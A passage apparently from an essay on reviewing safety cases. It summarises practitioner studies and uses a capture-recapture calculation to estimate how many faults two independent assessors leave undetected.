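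In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people, including two assessors from a US certifying agency. One assessor found that safety cases made it easier to explain to a manufacturer exactly what was wrong. But the participants rated navigating and understanding large safety cases as their biggest challenge, and also mentioned incomplete traceability.

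These studies record opinions. Barrett and colleagues did find important problems in a real argument, but nobody knows how many they missed. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that industries develop safety cases so differently that it is hard to determine which features affect safety.

A regulator could measure reviewers' performance by planting known mismatches in a copy of a safety case and counting how many they find. Two independent reviews of the same case would also give an estimate. Suppose one assessor finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second has found half of the first one's faults, so if both work independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the second has probably found about half of all the faults. That suggests a total of 20:

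12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two assessors have found 16 faults, which leaves about four. But if both tend to overlook the same faults, more than four will remain, just as the train misses more obstacles than expected when its detector and checker have the same weaknesses. For example, two safety engineers with no machine learning experience might find almost all the same faults and both overlook the training data.
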